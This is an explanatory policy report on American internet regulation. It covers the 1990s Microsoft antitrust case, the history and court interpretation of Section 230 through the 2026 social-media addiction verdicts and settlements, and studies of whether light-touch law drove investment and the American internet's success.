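
### Public money and antitrust

Thierer's phrase "born free" refers to regulation, not funding. The Defense Department paid for the original network, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, later supported the main long-distance links. The foundation restricted commercial traffic on those links for years and retired them in 1995. Werbach adds that the federal government was the largest institutional user of computer services, so it also supported the technology as a customer. The White House's Framework covers this history in half a sentence, then credits the internet's expansion mainly to the private sector.

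The government also used old laws against new companies. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft under antitrust law. They accused it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, chiefly by suppressing competition from Netscape, whose web browser might have made the choice of operating system less important. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the company split in two. A federal appeals court threw out that order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, and the Justice Department then settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct.

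American antitrust law dates from 1890, so the case is consistent with Cruz and Thierer's reliance on existing law. It also shows how slow existing law can be. America Online had bought the declining Netscape two years before the appeals court ruled. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the prosecution "far from an unequivocal success".

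### Where "light touch" fits

Federal policy on online content and commerce was light, except on copyright. But regulators limited what the owners of telephone lines could do, so that other companies could reach the public. The administration saw no contradiction between the two approaches. The Framework itself called for open access to networks "on a non-discriminatory basis" and for an independent regulator to promote competition.

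Later opponents of such rules have conceded that they worked. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concluded that the FCC's decisions contributed to the internet's success. The Free State Foundation (2009), which opposed applying the same approach to broadband, agreed that it had worked "for a considerable amount of time". It objected that telephone companies had since lost their dominance, as the FCC began to find in 2002. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the government later classed internet access as an information service outside the equal-treatment rules. Policy on the wires became light only after the commercial internet had taken off.

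Cruz's account of 1990s internet policy leaves out the duties on telephone companies. A fuller copy of that policy would leave new services alone but require the owners of essential inputs to sell to competitors on fair terms. Brookings proposes a similar requirement for AI, covering computing power and access to models instead of telephone lines.

| Activity | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Building the early network | Federal research funding | Enabled |
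| Attaching a modem to a telephone line | Carterfone decision (1968) and equipment standards (1975) | Restrained AT&T; enabled modem makers and users |
| Processing data or selling internet access | Computer Inquiries (from 1971) | Exempted from telephone regulation |
| Carrying competitors' data over telephone lines | Computer Inquiries (from 1971) | Restrained telephone companies; enabled data services |
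| Receiving dial-up calls | FCC access-charge decision (1983) | Exempted internet providers from per-minute charges |
| Leasing local telephone lines to competitors | Telecommunications Act (1996) | Restrained established telephone companies; enabled new ones |
| Hosting users' posts | Section 230 (1996) | Exempted from most liability |
| Sending indecent material to minors | Communications Decency Act (1996) | Restrained on paper, until *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) |
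| Selling goods and services online | Framework and Clinton's memorandum (1997) | Exempted from unnecessary new federal rules, as policy only |
| Hosting users' copies of copyrighted works | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | Exempted from damages if the host removes them on notice |
| Breaking digital locks on copyrighted works | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | Restrained |
| Using a software monopoly against a rival browser | Antitrust law, in the Microsoft case (1998 to 2001) | Restrained |
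| Selling internet access over cable | FCC decisions (1999) | Exempted from sharing duties |

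## What does Section 230 protect, and how have courts read it?

Section 230 protects an online service from most lawsuits over its users' posts, but not over its own words. The statute does not settle whether ranking posts, recommending them and automatically playing the next video are the platform's conduct or its users'. For more than twenty years, courts mostly sided with companies when the law was unclear. Since 2021, some courts have allowed lawsuits over the design of companies' products, and in March 2026 juries began to find against the companies.

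### Two message boards

Before 1996, American libel law treated publishers more harshly than distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable for a statement without knowing it was defamatory, while a distributor, such as a library or bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Rozenshtein's *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* traces the statute to two cases in which judges had to decide which rule applied to an online service.

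In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the owner of a news business sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in a forum it hosted. CompuServe did not review material before it appeared. The court compared the company to a newsstand, treated it as a distributor and ruled in its favour.

Prodigy, a competitor, did moderate its boards and advertised that it did. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, sued it in New York over comments on a finance board. In 1995 the judge held that Prodigy had acted like a newspaper and could be held liable as a publisher.

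After these two decisions, a service that tried to clean up its message boards risked a stricter liability rule than one that ignored them. The *Stratton Oakmont* judge saw this problem but expected the commercial rewards of a family-friendly service to outweigh the legal risk. His state trial court ruling bound no other judge, but it made national news within a day. America Online's general counsel said he hoped services would not have to choose between monitoring their boards and accepting liability for them.

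House members Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 in response. They also meant it as an alternative to the Senate's criminal ban on indecent material, one that encouraged companies to moderate without forcing them to. The committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills kept both provisions, for reasons that Rozenshtein says remain unclear. The Supreme Court then struck down most of the ban in *Reno v. ACLU*, and Section 230 survived.

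### What the text provides

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It contains two protections.

Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". Because the rule covers users, individuals can also claim the protection, for instance when they pass on somebody else's message.

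Under subsection (c)(2), a company does not owe damages if it voluntarily and in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The subsection also protects companies that supply filtering tools.

The main limit on Section 230's protection comes from its definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A newspaper can't use Section 230 to defend the articles on its website, because it is their content provider, but it can use it to defend readers' comments. The words "in part" allow a post to have more than one content provider, so a website that helps create a user's post can lose its protection for that post.

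The original law made three main exceptions, for federal criminal law, intellectual property law and the laws on the privacy of communications. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but under any inconsistent state or local law "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". Most injury suits rest on state law, so much of the section's practical effect comes from this preemption clause.

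In return for this protection, Section 230 requires providers only to tell new customers that parental-control products exist, a duty Congress added in 1998.

### One false post

Suppose that someone writes on a message board that a named dentist reuses needles. The claim is false, and the dentist reports it to the company that runs the board. The company's position depends on which law applies:

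| Situation | Distributor rule, before 1996 | Section 230, as most courts read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported the post | The host is not liable unless it had other reason to know | The host is not liable |
| The dentist reports it and the host removes it | The host has little to fear from the dentist | The host is not liable to the dentist, and has a defence if the author sues over the removal |
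| The dentist reports it and the host leaves it up | The dentist can sue the host as well as the author | The dentist can sue only the author |
| An employee of the host wrote the post | The host is liable as a publisher | The host is liable as a publisher |

The two laws differ most in the third situation. Under the distributor rule, the host has to decide whether the dentist is telling the truth, and it pays damages if it wrongly sides with the author. Section 230 lets the host ignore the dentist's report. If the author is anonymous and untraceable, the dentist may then have no one to sue.

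### Zeran and liability after notice

Section 230 does not mention distributors. A court could have read it as abolishing only the publisher rule, which would have let the dentist sue a host that ignored her report. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading.

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, an anonymous user posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The advertisement listed the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post, with instructions to ask for "Ken." Zeran could not change the number because he ran a business from it. He called America Online, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared over the following days. By the end of the month he was receiving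 an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio announcer then read the advertisement on air, and Zeran received death threats.

Zeran argued that America Online became liable as a distributor once he told it about the hoax. The judges held that distributor liability is only a kind of publisher liability, because deciding whether to leave up or remove a statement is a publisher's job, and Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as a publisher. They applied the law even though Congress passed it after the hoax, because Zeran filed his suit after the law was in place.

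Their practical argument has lasted better than their argument about definitions. If a complaint could create liability, a service with millions of users would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about each post. It could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence critics simply by calling their posts defamatory. Moderation would also become riskier, because a company that screened posts would learn of more bad ones.

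Cox and Wyden have said that the court read their law correctly. Rozenshtein cautions that two sponsors cannot speak for Congress. The committee's report covered Section 230 in half a page and discussed only the protection of services that restrict objectionable material. But Rozenshtein also points out that the text is broader than it needed to be just to overturn *Stratton Oakmont*, since it forbids treating services as publishers for any reason, not just because they moderate.

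Critics say the judges read their own purpose into the law. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* calls it ironic that they found a broad aim to promote free speech in part of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress wrote to encourage the screening and blocking of adult content. The decision also protected America Online equally whether it acted on Zeran's calls or ignored them, an odd result for a law meant to encourage moderation. The court said the original author would still be accountable, but nobody had identified him.

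The fear that hosts would remove posts on demand is reasonable when a host can't tell whether a statement is true. It is less persuasive in Zeran's case, where one phone call could have established that he was not selling T-shirts. Congress adopted a compromise for copyright a year later, when it let users contest a removal by counter-notice, but judges could hardly have invented such a procedure while deciding a libel case. Each of Carson's explanations of what went wrong therefore has some support, because the court chose the broader of two available readings and Congress had given it no middle course.

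Other courts followed *Zeran*. In *Doe v. AOL*, Florida judges applied it to a claim that rested explicitly on the distributor rule. Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010) wrote in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* that courts across the country had consistently adopted the broad reading. Carome had been America Online's lawyer in *Zeran*, but few people on either side dispute the point.

### Whose content, and whose conduct?

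Later plaintiffs mostly stopped arguing about notice. They tried to show that the harm came from something the company itself had done.

The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in 2008. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers by requiring them, so it had no protection for that part of its service. The site remained protected for what users wrote in a blank comments box. Judge Alex Kozinski warned in the same opinion that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" unless courts resolved close cases in favour of immunity.

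*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) left a larger class of lawsuits outside Section 230's protection. Snapchat had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three people aged between 17 and 20 died in a car that crashed at very high speed, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. The parents of two of them sued, alleging that many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead, holding that the parents were blaming Snap for an unsafe product and not for any message a user had sent. Lawsuits like this, which blame a product's features rather than the content users post on it, are called design claims.

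Recommendations are harder to classify because a recommendation is a feature, but its effect depends on the content it selects. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), relatives of an American student murdered by Islamic State gunmen in Paris sued over YouTube's promotion of the group's videos. The case gave the Supreme Court its first chance to interpret Section 230's protection for platforms. At oral argument, three justices said they were confused, and Justice Elena Kagan remarked that the members of the Court were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". The Court decided the case on other grounds and did not interpret the statute.

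In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had imitated a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. Weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, they are not information provided by another, so Section 230 does not cover them. Under this reasoning, a platform weakens its Section 230 defence if it establishes that the First Amendment protects its recommendations.

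The Ninth Circuit applies a different test, which it restated in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Judges take each claim separately and identify the duty that the company allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. It would bar a claim that a company had a duty to remove libels, but probably not a claim that it had a duty to switch off autoplay, since a company can do that without reviewing any videos.

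Design claims have had mixed results. Berg's *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (2025) reports that two boys whose abusers' videos of them had circulated on X could sue over negligence and a badly designed reporting system, but not over the claim that X had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Rohingya refugees argued that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage the hatred that led to attacks on their villages in Myanmar. Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in April 2026 because other people had written the posts. Plaintiffs therefore cannot avoid Section 230 just by calling a complaint a design claim. It is hard to see how the refugees' case would have failed under the Third Circuit's reasoning. Only the Supreme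 Court or Congress can settle that disagreement for the whole country.

Some judges would reconsider *Zeran* itself. In a 2024 case against Meta, Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit questioned whether Section 230 had ever abolished distributor liability. In a blog post, *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman accused him of ignoring dozens of precedents and what the statute's drafters had said.

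### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

Thousands of plaintiffs are suing the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that they deliberately addicted children through features such as autoplay and endless feeds. More than 3,300 of these suits are in California's state courts, and about 2,400 were in federal court in August 2026. The companies deny that their products caused a crisis in young people's mental health. Whether they did is a scientific question, and courts must separately decide whether Section 230 lets a jury consider it.

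The first case brought by an individual to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. A young woman whom the court identified as K.G.M. said her addiction to social media had led to depression and anxiety. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to the Reuters overview in The Standard. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

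Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, because an endless feed wouldn't hold people's attention if the posts were dull. But the same reasoning would shield almost any feature of a platform, since nearly all of them operate on users' content. The judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google have both appealed.

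New Mexico has won two much larger cases against Meta, and they concern different conduct:

- **Child safety.** On 24 March a jury found that Meta had failed to protect young users from sexual exploitation, and awarded $375 million. On 7 August a judge ordered a further $567 million for a youth mental health fund, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The total is $942 million.
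- **Privacy.** In October another jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and, The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* adds, about how it handles hate speech. The judge imposed penalties of $25 billion.

Meta says it will appeal both judgments. The second is more than 26 times as large as the first, but it reveals little about design claims because it penalizes Meta for its own statements to consumers, and Section 230 covers only information that comes from someone else.

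The largest settlement came in August, several days into a federal trial in California over the states' claims. Meta settled with nearly every state and agreed to change how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) puts the deal at up to $18 billion over ten years, while The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) says "more than" $18 billion. "Up to" is safer because Meta owes $5 billion of that only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar agreements with the states. Without that $5 billion, the deal is worth about $13 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, and Florida's own case against Meta continues in state court.

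TikTok settled separately with Alabama in September for up to $300 million, on condition that most states reach similar agreements with it. The companies settled with a rural Kentucky school district for $27 million just before what would have been the first trial of a school district's claims. More than 1,000 other districts have sued.

No other individual's case in Los Angeles has produced a verdict since March. The next two plaintiffs settled with some companies and dropped their claims against the rest. Two teenagers were due to go to trial together in November, but Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October and Snap, the last defendant, settled three days later, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). When companies settle, their chief executives don't have to testify. Settlements also set no precedent, so the legal basis for these payments remains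 largely untested on appeal.

### A defence, or a right not to stand trial?

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit decided when a company may appeal a ruling on Section 230. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal trial judge in Oakland, had ruled that the statute barred only some of the claims about Meta's features. Meta and TikTok wanted the appeals court to review her rulings before any trial.

American courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. An exception covers orders that meet three conditions: the order conclusively settles a question, the question is important and separate from the merits, and an appeal after the trial would come too late. Meta relied mainly on the third. If Section 230 gives it a right not to stand trial, holding the trial destroys that right, whoever wins.

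Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a unanimous panel, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company can still use such a defence after losing at trial. She noted that Congress has used the words "immunity from suit" in other laws, including an antitrust law, but not in Section 230. Meta pointed to the clause barring causes of action under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen read it as ordinary preemption, perhaps with some deliberate repetition. She added that the other two conditions also failed, partly because Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the question.

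EPIC, a privacy group that had backed the plaintiffs, acknowledges in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers the claims themselves. The companies can raise that question again after a final judgment.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this is too late, because the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit is enough to make many websites delete lawful posts. It gives the example of Roommates.com, which spent four more years and millions of dollars in court after the 2008 decision before it won. Techdirt also cites Jeff Kosseff, a historian of the statute, who says the committee deliberately added the disputed clause in 1996 to stop lawsuits. It lists judges in other circuits who had described Section 230 as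 an immunity from suit.

Cost is a fair concern, especially for small websites that can't afford four years of litigation. But trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at the outset, as one did with the Rohingya refugees' suit. The ruling removes a company's automatic right to appeal immediately when the judge refuses to dismiss. The company can still ask that judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked unsuccessfully over one group of claims, and did not ask over the claims in this appeal. Early appeals also delay plaintiffs' cases, and this one began in 2024 and ended in August 2026. Techdirt concedes that none of the older decisions it cites had squarely ruled on the right to an immediate appeal. In 2016 the Tenth Circuit, the only appeals court that had, reached the same conclusion as Nguyen.

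### What higher courts have yet to decide

The appeals from the Los Angeles verdict will test whether Section 230 allows a jury to treat an addictive design as negligence. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on 14 August that Meta had also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims. Meta settled with the states days later. If Nevada joined the settlement, the justices may have no live dispute to decide.

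Companies are also invoking Section 230 against new laws and in other kinds of cases. On 17 November, Meta, Apple and Google argued before the Ninth Circuit that Section 230 protects them from claims that they profit from illegal casino games in their app stores (Atkins, 2026, *Meta, Apple, Google Fight 'Casino Games' MDL At 9th Circ*).

Two weeks earlier, Meta, TikTok and Google had sued to block AB 1709, a California law that restricts features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for users under 16. Katzenberger and Mak explain in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law* that state legislators had begun to regulate design because laws about content raise First Amendment problems. Meta argues that arranging posts is protected expression, and that Section 230 overrides AB 1709 because the state law would make the company liable for how it presents other people's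 posts. If judges accept the Section 230 argument, states could lose the power to regulate these features in advance, and Congress would have to change Section 230 to restore it.

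## Did the light touch cause the American internet's success?

Light-touch law probably helped American internet companies raise money and grow, but the evidence usually cited doesn't show how much. The statistical studies below measure the effects of copyright and privacy rules, not of Section 230. They show that investors move money when legal risk changes, but not that law gave the United States its lead.

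### How a liability shield can attract investment

A service that hosts users' posts takes on a little legal risk with each one. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) imagines a venture capital firm in about 2005 deciding whether to back a site for sharing text, photos and video. The site has attracted millions of users in less than a year, but it loses money and needs cash to expand. If a court could hold the site responsible for what its users upload, the firm's investment might go to plaintiffs' lawyers. Even a court order without damages could force the site to hire more monitors than its revenue could ever pay for.

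In a hypothetical example, a start-up with $2 million a year to spend runs a site for reviews of local businesses. It receives 1,000 complaints a year about reviews, and five lead to lawsuits. If judges dismiss these suits at the outset, each costs $30,000 in legal fees. If they don't, each costs $200,000, and the company loses one of the five and pays $500,000 in damages.

| | Judges dismiss early | Judges let suits proceed |
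|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits a year | 5 | 5 |
| Legal fees | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Damages | $0 | $500,000 |
| Share of the company's budget | 7.5% | 75% |

Most of the extra cost is legal fees, so a company can win nearly all its cases and still fail. Veoh, a video site, defeated a copyright suit by Universal Music in 2009 but went bankrupt a few months later, and its founder partly blamed the legal battles.

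But a company without a shield would respond to a 75 percent bill by deleting reviews when someone complained, as the *Zeran* judges predicted, and most of the lawsuits would disappear. The shield's value to an investor therefore depends on the value of the posts that people complain about. A review site that removes every bad review on request has little left to offer, while a site for holiday photographs might lose little by removing the photos that draw complaints.

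### Chander's comparison of legal systems

Chander compares American law on copyright, privacy and liability for users' posts with that of the European Union, South Korea and Japan. He argues that Congress, the courts and the Clinton administration deliberately favoured internet companies, in what he calls a "cobbled industrial policy", while the other governments gave more weight to the people those companies might harm.

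His evidence consists of statutes and cases. In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals liable for defamatory posts about one man, and said portals had to remove plainly defamatory posts even if the victim had not asked. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers for Japan outside the country because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. In America, eBay largely won a trademark case brought by Tiffany, but in a similar case brought by L'Oréal, the EU's highest court told a national court to consider whether eBay should have realised that sellers were offering unlawful goods. Facebook warned prospective shareholders in 2012 that some foreign laws might protect it less than American law did.

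A comparison of four legal systems can't isolate the effect of law, because the countries differ in many other ways. The South Korean example also fits the thesis poorly. Two of the portals that lost in court, Naver and Daum, were successful Korean companies that had grown large at home without American-style immunity. Several of the foreign rulings came too late to explain which companies won the early market, since Google and Facebook were already very large when the Korean and L'Oréal cases ended.

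Some of Chander's evidence answers the objection about timing. A Tokyo court held a Japanese internet provider liable for defamatory messages as early as 1997, and a higher court reversed the decision only in 2001. In 2008 European lawyers still described websites' liability for users' content as unsettled. Legal uncertainty may deter investors as much as a strict law would.

He is also more cautious than his title suggests, writing that he has not discovered "the DNA for economic development" and that what works in one country may fail in another. He argues that the innovation also harmed the public, especially through lost privacy. He acknowledges research awards from Google.

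### Venture investment after the Cablevision decision

The closest statistical evidence concerns copyright. In 2006 the cable television company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store customers' programmes on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Broadcasters and film companies sued. A trial court ruled for them in 2007, but in August 2008 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the system did not infringe their copyrights.

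Lerner and Rafert (2015) asked in *Lost in the Clouds* whether the ruling made investors more willing to fund cloud computing, which stores and processes customers' data on remote machines. Investors had reason to worry about copyright because record companies had sued the backers of the music-sharing service Napster, who settled for what was, by one estimate, a nine-figure sum.

Lerner and Rafert used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much investment changed in the United States after the ruling, then subtracted the change in the EU, where the ruling did not apply, to cancel out anything that affected both places equally. Using data on 243 cloud companies, they found that cloud computing's share of venture investment in information technology rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. Depending on the statistical model, that amounted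 to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

Several checks support a legal explanation:

- Investment in American internet companies generally did not rise in the same way.
- It rose for companies that stored customers' files, but not clearly for those that sold ready-made software and had less to fear from copyright suits.
- It rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, than in other states.
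- Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses gained between 1.2 and 1.4 percent, relative to the market, on the day of the ruling and the day after.

The comparison relies on very little European investment, however. Investment in EU cloud companies averaged $7 million a quarter before the ruling and $8.9 million afterwards, while investment in American ones rose from $131 million to $184.7 million. A few European deals could therefore noticeably change the result. The ruling also came a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The study adjusts for economic growth and total technology investment, but the financial crisis may still have changed what European and American investors wanted to fund.

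Lerner and Rafert also report that French and German rulings against online television recorders reduced cloud investment in those countries. In France, the reduction was relative: investment grew, but less than in the rest of the EU. Venture capitalists put nothing into French cloud companies in the three years before the ruling and an average of $450,000 a quarter in the two years after it.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group that Schruers now heads, paid for part of this research. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). The group had an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can use the published checks to judge the result.

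Section 230 does not cover copyright, so this study tests the mechanism but not the statute. It shows that investors can respond to one court ruling about the risk of storing other people's material, but not whether the public gained. As Lerner and Rafert acknowledge, established firms may have changed their investment and creators may have produced less.

### What investors say they would do

Le Merle, Sharma and colleagues (2011) surveyed 189 American angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, and interviewed 24 venture capitalists for *The Impact of Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*, a study financed by Google. More than 70 percent of the angels said that tougher piracy rules for sites with user uploads would deter them from investing, according to a press release excerpted by Digital Scholarship.

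A 2014 survey of 330 investors in eight countries, which Le Merle describes in *New Fifth Era Perspective Released*, later had similar results. Engine's *Report on Impact of Copyright Law on Investment* says that 78 percent of them would avoid investing in sites for user-uploaded music or video if new rules increased the risk of liability for users' infringement.

These answers are weaker evidence than the Cablevision study, because an investor who dislikes a proposed rule can say it would stop him investing at no risk to himself. Like that study, they concern copyright. They still show that investors think about liability, which a sceptic might doubt.

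### European privacy rules, advertising and investment

Privacy studies test a different part of light-touch policy. The United States chose not to pass a general privacy law for the internet, so its companies were free to collect user data and sell advertising based on it. Chander considers this freedom especially important for companies that launched products quickly and revised them by trial and error.

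In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) measured how EU restrictions on this kind of data collection affected advertising. They used survey answers from 3.3 million people who had been randomly exposed to 9,596 banner campaigns. After the laws took effect, European banner advertisements became far less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy, relative to advertisements in other countries. They found the largest losses on general sites such as news sites, where advertisers can infer little about the reader from the subject of the page.

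Exposure to the advertisements was random, so the study can measure the effect of each one. Its comparison between Europe and other countries is less reliable, because countries did not adopt privacy laws at random. The study also measures what people said they would buy, not what they bought. It still supports one part of the argument, that privacy rules can reduce the income of sites that depend on advertising.

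A second group of studies examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which became enforceable in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in Europe and America and estimated that the law reduced the weekly number of European deals by 17.6 percent and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6 percent. They had only about four months of data from after the law took effect. Two of the three researchers had support from outside institutes, the NET Institute and Data Catalyst.

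The published version, summarised in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), covers more than five years, ending in April 2019. It finds 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in Europe relative to the United States. The drop was about 31 percent for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom specific to America probably doesn't explain the drop. The effects were larger in the first six months, and some lasted through the next six.

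Newer work suggests that American investors accounted for much of the decline. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by European investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. In a revision under the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend more on data with those that depend less. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in financing rounds with American investors and no European ones.

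These results make it likely that the GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups somewhat in the short run, but they don't explain why Europe had already fallen behind by 2018. The effect is also small compared with the gap between European and American investment. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.7 percent of output in the United States and 0.2 percent in the EU, according to figures cited by Jia and colleagues in the 2025 paper. If repealing the GDPR restored every lost deal, and the money invested rose in proportion, the European figure would reach about 0.27 percent.

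Defenders of the light touch can answer that Europe had privacy rules long before the GDPR, and that small disadvantages add up over twenty years. That may be true, but these studies cannot test it because they follow investment for only months or a few years.

### Europe's own liability protection

In 2000 the EU exempted hosts from liability for illegal material that they did not know about or that they removed promptly once they knew. Europe still produced few large platforms. If protection from liability had been the decisive factor, Europe should have produced more of them.

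Chander replies that the European protection was much weaker than Section 230. It let national governments impose duties to detect illegal material, set out no detailed procedure for complaints and made court orders against hosts easier to obtain. The EU's highest court did not make clear until 2011 and 2012 that copyright owners could not force internet companies to filter everything their users sent. The two protections were alike mainly in purpose, which weakens Schonander and MacCarthy's comparison.

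His reply has a limit, though. YouTube became the world's largest video site under American copyright law's notice-and-takedown rule, which is also conditional. Unlike a European rival, it had Section 230's protection against libel and most other claims. Still, its success shows that a site can grow even when its protection from its most dangerous kind of lawsuit is conditional.

China is a harder case for the thesis. It censors heavily and holds platforms responsible for what users post, yet it has produced some of the world's largest internet companies. Defenders of the thesis can correctly point out that China blocked American competitors, so Chinese companies did not have to beat them in open competition. But the example also shows that a huge home market can sometimes produce the success that defenders credit to the law.

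### Capital, language, universities, defence and immigration

Venture capital is the rival explanation best supported by data. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU 11, according to the 2025 paper by Jia and colleagues. American venture capitalists had backed chip and computer companies for decades before 1996, so internet policy cannot have created their industry. Defenders of the light touch can argue that investors follow opportunity and that favourable laws helped attract them, which may explain some of the industry's later growth.

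Market size also matters. In the mid-1990s an American start-up could reach about 260 million people in one language, while a European one had to translate its service and deal with several legal systems. Britain, Canada and Australia provide a partial test of Section 230's effect. They share the language, had no equivalent law and produced few global platforms, as defenders of the light touch would expect. But they also had much smaller home markets, and their ambitious founders could move to California.

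American universities trained many of the founders, and Google began as research at Stanford. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021) reviews the literature and lists business culture and ties to research universities among four major factors in Silicon Valley's rise. But good research was not enough, since Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a European laboratory. Chander adds that other parts of the United States had both universities and money without matching Silicon Valley. Section 230 can't explain that difference, because it applied equally in Boston and Palo Alto.

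The military funded the first network and bought many of Silicon Valley's early products. Those purchases help explain why engineers and suppliers were already in the Valley in 1996. Defenders of the light touch can fairly reply that the purchases do not explain who profited from the web, since the network was open to Europeans by then.

Immigration also supplied founders. Sergey Brin of Google, Jerry Yang of Yahoo and Pierre Omidyar of eBay came to the United States from the Soviet Union, Taiwan and France. All three arrived as children, so light regulation did not attract them, though it may have encouraged later entrepreneurs to choose America.

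The best defence of the light touch accepts these other causes and argues that the law worked in combination with them. Chander cites the legal scholar Kevin Davis, who points out that a law may have no effect unless other conditions are present. A liability shield does little in a country without venture capital, and venture capitalists may avoid a business that one lawsuit could destroy. If so, there is no sensible way to assign the law a percentage of the credit. A legislator can still ask what would happen if one law changed and everything else stayed the same. The Cablevision and GDPR studies address that question for copyright and privacy.

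### American and European growth

Cruz's argument rests on a much broader comparison, between the American and European economies as a whole. They were roughly the same size in dollars in 1993, and the American economy is now about 50% larger. That gap has at least three components, and internet policy could have affected only part of it.

The first is the exchange rate. One euro bought about 83 American cents at its low point in October 2000 and about $1.60 in July 2008, so the same European output was worth nearly twice as many dollars in 2008. Economists avoid this problem by adjusting for prices in each place, a method called purchasing power parity. The two economies are still close in total size on that basis.

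Population growth accounts for more of the difference. Since 1993 the US population has grown by about 30 percent, to 340 million, while the population of the EU's present members has grown by about 7 percent, to 450 million. Even if output per person had grown equally fast in both places, the American economy would have grown by more than a fifth relative to the EU's.

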